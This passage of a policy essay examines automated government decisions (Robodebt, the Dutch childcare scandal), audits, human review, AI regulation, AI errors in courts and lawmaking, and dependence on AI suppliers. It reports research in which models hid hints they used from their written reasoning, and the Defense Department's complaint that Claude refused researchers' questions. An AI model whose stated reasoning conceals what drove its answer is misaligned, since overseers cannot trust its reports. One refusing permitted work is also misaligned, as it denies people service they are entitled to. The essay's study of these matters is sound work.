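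Software can make government decisions easier to challenge in some ways. A program that applies a published formula can log every figure it uses and repeat the calculation exactly. But automation can also take away what people need to challenge a decision. If a model has learned from past cases, there may be no written rule to look up. If the log keeps only a score, nobody can check the facts behind it. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame its supplier, and the supplier can say it built what the agency ordered.

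A language model can write a fluent explanation for refusing an application, but the explanation may not describe the computation that led to the refusal. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When the models used a hint to reach their answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Newer models may do better, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that no reliable method exists for confirming that the reasoning a model displays is the reasoning it performed. Human officials can also give false reasons, but a lawyer can question them under oath and compare their answers with their emails.

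The volume of automated decisions also weakens review. A caseworker handles hundreds of decisions, while software can make millions, far more than any tribunal could examine one by one. An agency could use AI to check the software, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that a person would still have to understand and trust the checking system.

Trade secrecy can keep reviewers from seeing how a decision was made. Houston's school district used a private company's software to score its teachers and relied on the scores when deciding whom to dismiss. The company kept its code secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' lawsuit to go ahead because they had no meaningful way to check for mistakes. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify.

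### Robodebt

Australia reduces many social security benefits when a recipient earns money in the same fortnight. For years, the Department of Human Services compared the income recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand, asking employers for details where necessary. In 2015 the department began replacing these reviews with an automated process, later known as Robodebt. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

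The tax office's figures often covered a whole year, but by law a recipient's benefit depended on what she had earned in each fortnight. If she did not explain a discrepancy, or confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the fortnights it covered.

A student might live on benefits from July to December, finish her course, and earn A$26,000 in a job from January to June. Australia's tax year runs from July to June, so the software treats her as earning A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. In a simplified version of the real rates, her benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

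| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$550 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$550 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$100 | Not claimed |
| Apparent overpayment | A$450 | A$0 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the scheme's 10 percent penalty, although the student owes nothing. Averaging also understates her earnings from January, but she claimed no benefit then, so this does not offset the error. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness for the commission, explained on the blog Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

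The department made the error hard to correct. It left its compliance team's phone number out of its letters so that people would have to respond online. It asked for proof of earnings from up to five years earlier, though its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Many letters went to old addresses, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact, so officials could have predicted that averaging would decide most cases. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online scheme.

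In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised officials that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was necessary. After the department started sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016, newspapers reported many plainly wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister explaining why averaging caused them.

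The bodies that should have stopped the scheme did not. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials falsely told him that they had changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. He reported that the debts were accurate "based on the available information", and for years ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, set aside some debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so few people noticed. In August 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was not permissible, but the department that had requested it never had it finalised.

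Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, ended the practice by going to the Federal Court in 2019 with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. But the government's lawyers had also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, who advised in September that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In November the government stopped raising debts this way and conceded Amato's case, five years after the first legal warning.

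The Australian government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 victims of the Robodebt scheme and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. After new evidence emerged at the inquiry, claimants reopened their class action and won a further A$475 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. The same article reports that the inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides. A court approved the settlement in June 2026, bringing the total cost to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The government had expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save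 A$1.7 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government now plans to exempt the compensation from income tests so that it will not reduce anyone's benefits.

Few officials have faced consequences. The commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The investigators referred neither to prosecutors, because what the two had admitted during the investigation could not be used in a criminal trial.

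### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and settles the account later. Parents have to pay part of the cost themselves. Until 2019, officials read the law to mean that a parent who could not document the whole cost was entitled to nothing. A parent who had received €15,000 and could not prove she had paid the last €500 of her own share could therefore have to repay all of it.

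From 2013 the Dutch tax authority scored childcare benefit applications with a risk model that learned from past cases, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether applicants were Dutch citizens as an indicator of risk, which it judged unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

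In 2014 officials also stopped payments to about 300 families who had used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven, without establishing that each family had done anything wrong. They refused an affordable repayment plan to any parent they decided had acted with intent or gross negligence. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

Here too, officials ignored warnings. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the agency had acted unlawfully in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. The National Ombudsman also recommended compensation in August 2017. Parents who went to court mostly lost, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

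The parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept pursuing their cases. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws obtained the documents that showed what had happened. A parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. In its reply to the report, the government called the affair a black page in the history of Dutch government. A second inquiry, which reported in February 2024, examined fraud policy from 1992 to 2021 and faulted the executive, the courts and parliament.

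The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, and the cost of redress has grown to several billion euros. The court changed course more than five years after the Eindhoven decision, and many families waited years more for compensation.

Neither scandal required advanced AI. Robodebt's decisive step was simple division, and Dutch officials applied the all-or-nothing rule themselves. A more capable system might have accounted for students' irregular earnings, but it would not have made the two governments follow the written advice they already had that they were acting unlawfully.

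### What appeals miss and audits find

People could appeal in both countries, yet the errors continued for years, partly because appeals correct only the errors that people contest. If a system makes a million decisions and gets 1 percent wrong, it makes 10,000 errors. If 5 percent of the people affected by those errors appeal and all of them win, 9,500 errors remain. A manager who looked only at the appeals would see 500 reversals in a million decisions and might believe that the error rate was 0.05 percent rather than 1 percent.

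Five percent is an assumption, but there is good reason to expect a low figure. To appeal against a Robodebt, recipients had to work out from the department's documents what it had done, which the commission called virtually impossible. They also needed the confidence to dispute a government debt. Wrong decisions often did the most harm to the people least able to appeal.

Suppose the office also audits a random 2,000 of the million cases by having reviewers decide them again, and the reviewers find 20 errors. They can then estimate that 1 percent of all the decisions are wrong, with a margin of about 0.4 points, which means roughly 6,000 to 14,000 people. The audit itself corrects only 20 cases, far fewer than the appeals did, but its main value is in revealing causes. If 15 of the 20 errors come from averaged income, the office can find and redo every decision that used averaging, which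 would correct about 7,500 errors.

A sample of this size can still miss serious harm to a small group. If the system wrongly refuses half of the 1,000 applicants who have a rare disability, only about two members of that group will be in the sample. Auditors should therefore sample extra cases from groups for whom a mistake is likely or especially damaging.

Auditors also have to start from the original evidence. The Ombudsman examined Robodebt's internal rules and concluded that they reflected the law. If he had checked fifty debts against payslips, he would probably have found that many of the debts were wrong, whatever officials told him about the legal advice.

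The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended publishing the tribunal's significant social security decisions and setting up a system to bring them to senior officials' attention. Sharing decisions this way would make appeals more useful, because one successful appeal can correct thousands of decisions if the responsible agency has to look for similar cases. According to Services Australia, which replaced the Department of Human Services, the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. It did not accept a further proposal to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents, which had helped hide how Robodebt was approved.

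### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

Many laws try to make automation safe by requiring a person to review the software's output. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 such policies in a 2022 article and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He argues that human review can even do harm by reassuring the public about a flawed system and shifting the blame for its mistakes onto the reviewer.

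Green bases this partly on experiments in which he and the computer scientist Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict whether people awaiting trial would break the conditions of their release. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score made better predictions than those who did not, but worse ones than the algorithm alone. They could not reliably tell when the score was accurate.

Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found a more encouraging case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused the county's software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had heard what the caller said and could look up the family's records, whereas Green and Chen's participants knew only a few facts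 about each defendant and had no professional experience of such cases.

Human review is most likely to work when reviewers have their own information about the case and enough time to use it. An official who has to approve 400 decisions in a working day has just over a minute for each and will rarely open the file. Reviewers also need to know that disagreeing with the software will not count against them. Those who stop making decisions themselves may gradually lose the skill to spot a bad one.

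An agency can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by inserting cases with known errors into their ordinary work. If they catch 4 of 50, the agency should not present their review as a safeguard. Green proposes requiring agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that people can oversee it effectively.

### Registers, impact assessments and reasons

A public register lists the algorithms a government uses and what they are for. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020, and the Netherlands started a national one in 2022. The British government made entries compulsory for its main departments in 2024, but in November that year The Guardian found that none had yet registered a system under the new rule. Dozens of entries followed in 2025. Registers help journalists and lawyers discover that a system exists, whereas people with Robodebt debts had to work that out for themselves.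 But agencies write their own entries, which can mislead. Officials told Cabinet that Robodebt would not change how they assessed income, and they could have written the same in a register.

In an impact assessment, an agency considers the harm a system could do before starting to use it. Canadian federal agencies fill in a questionnaire that assigns each system one of four impact levels, and at the upper two a person has to make the final decision. But the agency answers the questions itself, and may be reluctant to give answers that would delay its project. An assessment would be more useful if it included tests that outsiders could repeat. The student who earned A$26,000 in half a year would be a good test case for Robodebt, since anyone who knows the law can work out that she owes nothing. An agency could publish a few hundred such cases and show that its software decides them correctly.

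Giving people the reasons for a decision helps them more directly. Under the European Union's data protection law, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind a fully automated decision. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of an Austrian who was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check, and explained what the law requires. The company must explain in plain terms how it used the person's data to reach the result, and a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. Governments could require the same disclosure in their contracts with software suppliers.

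Explaining a decision by listing the steps behind it works well for a formula, because a person can check whether the steps lead to the result. It is much less useful for a language model, whose explanation may not match how it produced its answer. When an agency uses a language model, it should instead cite the facts and the rule that justify the decision, whatever the software did. If an official cannot justify the decision this way from the case file, the agency should not make it.

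### The AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on systems it calls high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, and many used in policing, migration, courts, education and employment. Suppliers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and build in logging. Public bodies that use the systems must assign trained people to oversee them, keep the logs and assess the effect on fundamental rights. Anyone seriously affected by a decision will be able to demand an explanation of the AI's role in it.

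Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month.

| Systems | High-risk duties begin |
|---|---|
| AI used in sensitive areas such as benefits, policing and migration | December 2, 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts | August 2, 2028 |

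Companies had argued, fairly, that the technical standards they needed for compliance were not ready. But until the end of 2027, people will have to rely mainly on data protection law, national administrative law and the courts. Public authorities also have until August 2030 to make the high-risk systems they already use comply, unless they significantly change a system's design.

The Act would probably have covered the Dutch risk model, which learned from data and helped to decide whom the authority would investigate. Robodebt, which divided a year's income by 26, would probably have fallen outside it, because the Act defines AI as systems that infer how to produce their outputs and excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. A government that wants to prevent another Robodebt therefore needs a law on automated decisions of every kind, as the Australian commission recommended.

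The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe it as the first binding international treaty to link AI explicitly to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It requires parties to document AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, and to give the people concerned enough information to contest decisions. Signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from member states, and had not reached that number by the end of 2025.

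Even in force, the convention would be weaker than the AI Act. It sets no fines, creates no new court, exempts national security, and lets governments choose how far to apply its terms to private companies. It could matter most in countries without their own AI law, because judges there could use it to interpret existing rights.

### Are human officials any better?

Human officials can also be opaque, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge. A caseworker may act on a hunch and write down a different reason afterwards. Officials can be inconsistent too. In a 2007 study of American asylum cases, Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that one immigration judge in Miami had granted asylum to 88 percent of Colombian applicants and another judge in the same court to 5 percent. A program that applied one rule to all the applicants would at least have made the outcome depend less on which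 judge heard the case.

Software can also make better predictions. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied hundreds of thousands of bail decisions in New York City. Using a simulation, they estimated that judges who followed an algorithm's predictions could have jailed up to 42 percent fewer defendants without any increase in crime. Results in practice have been more modest. When Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores, Megan Stevenson found only small changes in whom they released, and these faded as judges returned to their old habits.

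Automation brings the clearest gains when it grants people something they are already entitled to. In Michigan, people with old convictions could ask a court to clear their records, but J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found that only 6.5 percent of those eligible had their records cleared within five years. In 2023 the state began clearing many records automatically, and the first round reached about a million people. The old procedure relied heavily on human judgement, but most of the people it was supposed to help did not benefit, for much the same reasons that few people appeal.

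The objection is a good reason to automate some decisions and to hold officials to the same standards as software, but it does not justify a system that nobody can challenge. An unfair caseworker harms the people on her own list, and colleagues may notice that her decisions differ from theirs or refuse to go along with her. A mistake in a national program applies to everyone at once, and no colleague is deciding similar cases differently.

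When software wrongly approves a benefit, the state usually loses some money, whereas a wrong refusal or debt can leave a family unable to pay its rent. An office could therefore let software approve straightforward claims and send every likely refusal to an official with the file and the time to read it. Under Robodebt, by contrast, software decided against people, and staff became involved mainly when someone protested. Automating only approvals would save less money. It could also leave some people with good claims waiting in the slower queue for an official, so auditors would need to sample that queue too.

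## Keeping legislatures, courts and agencies competent and independent of AI suppliers

An official can properly check an automated decision only if she could have made it herself. Legislatures, courts and agencies therefore need staff who maintain their own skills, and they also need to be able to operate without any one AI supplier.

### The claim that AI destroys institutions

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, doubt that institutions can adopt AI and stay competent. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the press. They think AI does this damage even when people use it as its makers intend.

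Some argue that AI weakens expertise because its answers look reliable, so staff hand over work that takes judgement and lose the skills they no longer use. New employees normally learn from the people they replace, and this stops when software takes over a post. When the AI is wrong, someone has to find and fix the mistake, which takes time from other work.

AI also removes the points where people stop to think about a decision and take responsibility for it. Staff find it harder to see, question or adapt a rule once it is built into software, and a person can refuse a bad order that software would carry out. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch, which turned out to be a false alarm.

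People who consult software instead of each other get less practice dealing with colleagues who disagree. An institution that has lost its expertise, its ability to correct itself and its members' commitment can no longer adapt. The public stops seeing it as legitimate, and it does not survive.

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replies that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. In an abstract reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he argues that they seem to compare it with ideal institutions, and that real ones often fall short. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, for example, the alternative to imperfect advice from AI may be no advice at all. Perlman wants to weigh the costs and benefits of each use. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, suggests that Hartzog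 and Silbey are instead applying a precautionary principle because they fear a catastrophic and irreversible loss.

Perlman's objection is a good one. The officials behind Robodebt ignored their own lawyers, and they weren't using advanced AI. But a fair comparison also has to cover a long enough period. An agency that uses AI instead of hiring trainees may do better work this year but have nobody able to check the AI in ten years.

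The evidence for Hartzog and Silbey's argument is also uneven. Researchers have measured loss of skill directly, and individual cases show people approving work they have not examined. The argument about isolation relies partly on a survey about "workslop", AI-generated work that makes extra work for whoever receives it. In that survey, 42 percent of recipients saw the sender as less trustworthy. That finding shows irritation with bad work more than a loss of solidarity. Nobody has yet documented an institution that failed because of AI.

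### Whether reliance on AI weakens skill

Some of the best evidence from experienced professionals comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before its introduction and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The doctors may have come to rely on the software, but the study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

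Two randomised experiments tested how AI assistance affects people who are still learning a skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students mathematics practice with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in research at Anthropic, asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without, and were not clearly faster. Engineers who asked the AI for explanations tended to score better than those who let it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so this comparison was not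 randomised.

These results make it likely that AI can stop beginners from learning a job, depending on how they use it. They are weaker evidence on whether a tax official with twenty years' experience will lose her skills. None of the studies followed officials, and none lasted long enough to show what happens to an office over a decade.

### Mistakes that nobody caught

In autumn 2025, prosecutors in Nevada County, California, filed documents containing falsehoods in four felony cases after using AI to write or proofread them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (2026). Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message* (2026) describes one brief that cited eight court decisions, of which three did not exist and three others did not support the prosecutor's claims. The prosecutors' office called these "scrivener's errors", or slips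 in copying.

The Court of Appeal twice refused to impose sanctions. In January 2026 the California Supreme Court told it to look at the matter again, and in August it appointed a judge to consider whether to sanction the district attorney, Jesse Wilson.

Madison Maxwell, who joined the office in 2024 in her first job after law school, oversaw three of the four cases. She said in a sworn declaration that a supervisor had urged prosecutors to use AI, although the office had no policy or training on it, and had refused to let her report the errors to the court immediately. Maxwell faces sanctions, so she has a reason to blame the office. She also says she can't tell whether each error came from AI, her own drafting or an illness. The office says an audit covering 18 months found no pattern of AI errors beyond the four cases.

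A beginner relied on AI with few experienced colleagues to learn from, which is close to what Hartzog and Silbey fear. But senior staff had left because of a reorganisation, by Maxwell's account, so AI made an existing weakness more dangerous.

In October 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that their staff had used AI in drafting court orders that contained serious errors. An intern had used ChatGPT in one case, and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other. Both judges said the orders had gone out before the usual review.

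Courts need more than a disclosure that AI helped write a document. ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* reported that in November 2026 Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Arizona, could not determine whether there was probable cause and so released a man arrested for drunk driving. The arrest report ended with a note that AI had helped write it from the trooper's account, but the original account was not attached, so Fenzel could not tell which statements were the trooper's own. He did not find that any statement was false, and prosecutors later charged the man.

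### Drafting laws and regulations

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write a bill to stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. He revealed how he had written it only after the council passed it unanimously. The bill was short enough for councillors to judge by reading it.

A draft that relies on outside facts is harder to judge. In 2024 Alaska's education commissioner used AI to help draft a policy on phones in schools, and the Alaska Beacon found that the draft cited academic studies that did not exist. Traces of these errors remained in the version the state board of education voted on.

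ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations and had already used it for an unpublished aviation rule. According to meeting notes, its general counsel told staff that rules didn't have to be perfect and said, "We want good enough." Faster drafting has some value because people can wait years for a necessary regulation, but staff also learn about a problem by drafting. If software wrote a nitrate rule in twenty minutes, for example, the agency responsible might never discover why small waterworks need more time to comply.

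Agencies can't avoid these errors just by paying consultants. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte repaid part of a fee of about A$440,000 to the Australian government after Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found invented references in the firm's report on automated welfare penalties. The report also contained a made-up quotation from the judgment in Deanna Amato's Robodebt case. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model.

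Parliaments have begun to write guidelines on using AI. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body, published a set of 40 in 2024, and the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, published its own in December of that year. Both organisations recommend that people remain responsible for decisions and that members and staff receive training. The guidelines are voluntary, so each parliament still has to turn them into rules for particular tasks.

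### Who signs, what they check and how they practise

Some offices already have rules of this kind. Prosecutors in Salt Lake County use AI to search evidence and find relevant cases but not to write motions, according to KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence* (2026). If five officers each record a 45-minute incident, a lawyer has almost four hours of video to review. She can use AI to find the important minutes and then watch them herself.

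A California appeals court said in July 2026 that lawyers can't delegate the checking of AI-generated quotations to a paralegal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) quotes the decision. A lawyer had used AI to add quotations to a brief and expected his paralegal to verify them, but she thought he already had. The court said relying on her would have been inappropriate even without the misunderstanding, because lawyers have to read the authorities they cite.

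Arizona's state police require troopers to check AI-assisted reports against body-camera video and supervisors to review the reports, according to WOKV's *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report*. These rules and the failures above suggest the following procedure.

| Task | What AI may do | Who signs | What that person checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting evidence or comments | Transcribe, search and point to passages | The lawyer or analyst on the case | The original passages and a random sample of the rest |
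| Legal brief | Suggest relevant cases | The lawyer who files it | Every decision cited, by reading it |
| Police or inspection report | Draft from a recording and notes | The officer, then a supervisor | The draft against the recording, with the original notes attached |
| Bill or regulation | Suggest wording and find conflicts with existing law | A named drafter and the responsible official | Every factual claim, and the reason for each exception |
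| Judgment, criminal charge or refusal of a benefit | Search the file | The judge, prosecutor or caseworker | The evidence, before writing the reasons personally |

At ten minutes each, reading the eight decisions in the Nevada County brief would have taken 80 minutes. An office that counts the hours AI saves without subtracting the time spent on these checks will overestimate the benefit.

Staff also need regular practice without AI. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Stephen Casner and colleagues then tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their manual flying had held up fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the usual displays. For officials, too, the skill most at risk may be following a whole case rather than carrying out a single step.

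An office could have trainees learn each task without AI first and have everyone else do a random tenth of their work without it. Suppose a task takes four hours without AI and two with it, including the checks. Doing a tenth of the tasks unaided raises the average to 2.2 hours, so the office gives up a tenth of the time AI saves. Nobody has tested whether a tenth is enough to keep staff competent. If the unaided work gets slower or worse over a year or two, the office should increase the share.

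### Chips, clouds and built-in rules

A competent office can still depend on a supplier it doesn't control. Nvidia designs most of the chips that run large AI models, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones. An agency can do little about this, but a shortage would probably raise the price of AI before making it unavailable.

A cloud provider can cut off a customer quickly. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have roughly 60 percent of the world market for cloud computing. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product. A court that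 prepares its cases with an American company's AI could lose access to it in the same way.

Developers also train models to refuse some requests and to handle disputed subjects in particular ways. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents setting out how their models should behave. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that a government that builds such a model into its work transfers some authority over public values from elected officials to the developer. For example, a model that avoids taking sides might give a fringe theory as much space as the medical evidence when summarising comments on the nitrate rule, although nobody at the agency chose that policy.

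Governments can also use their buying power to influence these rules. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Neutrality is a reasonable requirement for a public service, but an administration that decides what counts as neutral could push its own views into every agency's software.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

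In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million. The department later wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When talks broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. He issued the formal decision on March 3, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The decision barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain.

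The Department of War has a serious democratic argument that, because voters choose the president and Congress, an unelected company such as Anthropic should not be able to veto an operation the law permits. The department also feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the department's evidence, which included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would break its terms of use.

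Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also said that "lawful" was too weak a limit on surveillance, because agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Seventeen former national security officials supported the company in court in October, arguing that the department had announced its decision before finding reasons for it, and that other developers would now be afraid to set safety limits.

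The courts have split because the department made its two designations under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It held that the law used for that designation does not require malice, so it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could influence it through updates. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

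These rulings concern the powers of a government department and don't settle who ought to limit military AI. A government should be free to choose another supplier, and a company should be free to refuse some kinds of work. But a company's limits are a weak protection for the public. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic, and any company can change its terms. If Congress wants to restrict mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, it would do better to pass a law that binds the department whichever model it buys. Until then, punishing a supplier for its limits removes one of the few existing checks.

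### What independence costs

| Remedy | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | One company raising prices, changing its terms or withdrawing | A second contract and regular testing |
| Open-weight models | A developer withdrawing or changing the model | Computers, engineers and often weaker performance |
| In-house expertise | Relying on the supplier's own account of its product | Salaries that compete with industry |
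| Exit clauses | Losing data or service during a change of supplier | Possibly a higher price, and time to rehearse |
| Publicly drafted model rules | Developers alone deciding how the model treats disputed subjects | A consultation and further training of the model |

Having two suppliers helps only if staff can switch between them. An agency might run 500 past cases through its backup model every year and compare the results. At fifteen minutes a case, this would take 125 hours. If both models run on the same company's cloud, they can still fail together.

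Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an agency can run one on its own computers, where the developer can't switch it off. The agency then has to maintain and secure the model, which still behaves as its developer trained it to. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model whose training data and methods are also public. Outsiders can therefore examine how it came to behave as it does, although it is less capable than the best commercial models.

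Exit clauses are the easiest remedy to write. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers move to a competitor. From January 2027, it also bans charges for switching. But the law can't transfer the forms, training and habits that an agency may have built around one product.

The public can help write a model's rules, at least on a small scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles using the online platform Polis, and trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. It performed about as well as a model trained on Anthropic's own principles and showed less social bias in tests. But Anthropic kept control of the process and did not have to use the public's principles in its products.

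In-house expertise should come first because the other remedies depend on it. Someone has to compare AI models, run open ones and notice when a contract lacks an exit clause. Since 2023, the British government has had its own team of AI engineers, which builds tools for departments. A small town can't afford such a team, but several towns could share one.

### Whether public bodies can oversee the developers

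The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

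Using these powers takes people who understand the models as well as their developers do. The Commission's AI Office had a little over 125 staff in 2025 and had many duties besides examining models. It can hire outside experts, but many of the best-qualified have worked for the developers or hope to.

The United States relies more on promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on advanced AI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in September 2026, but no court can enforce it. In Bovens's terms, the auditor may be able to ask questions, but the accord gives no public forum the power to impose consequences.

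Some states have binding laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Developers must also describe how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. These laws may not last, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome.

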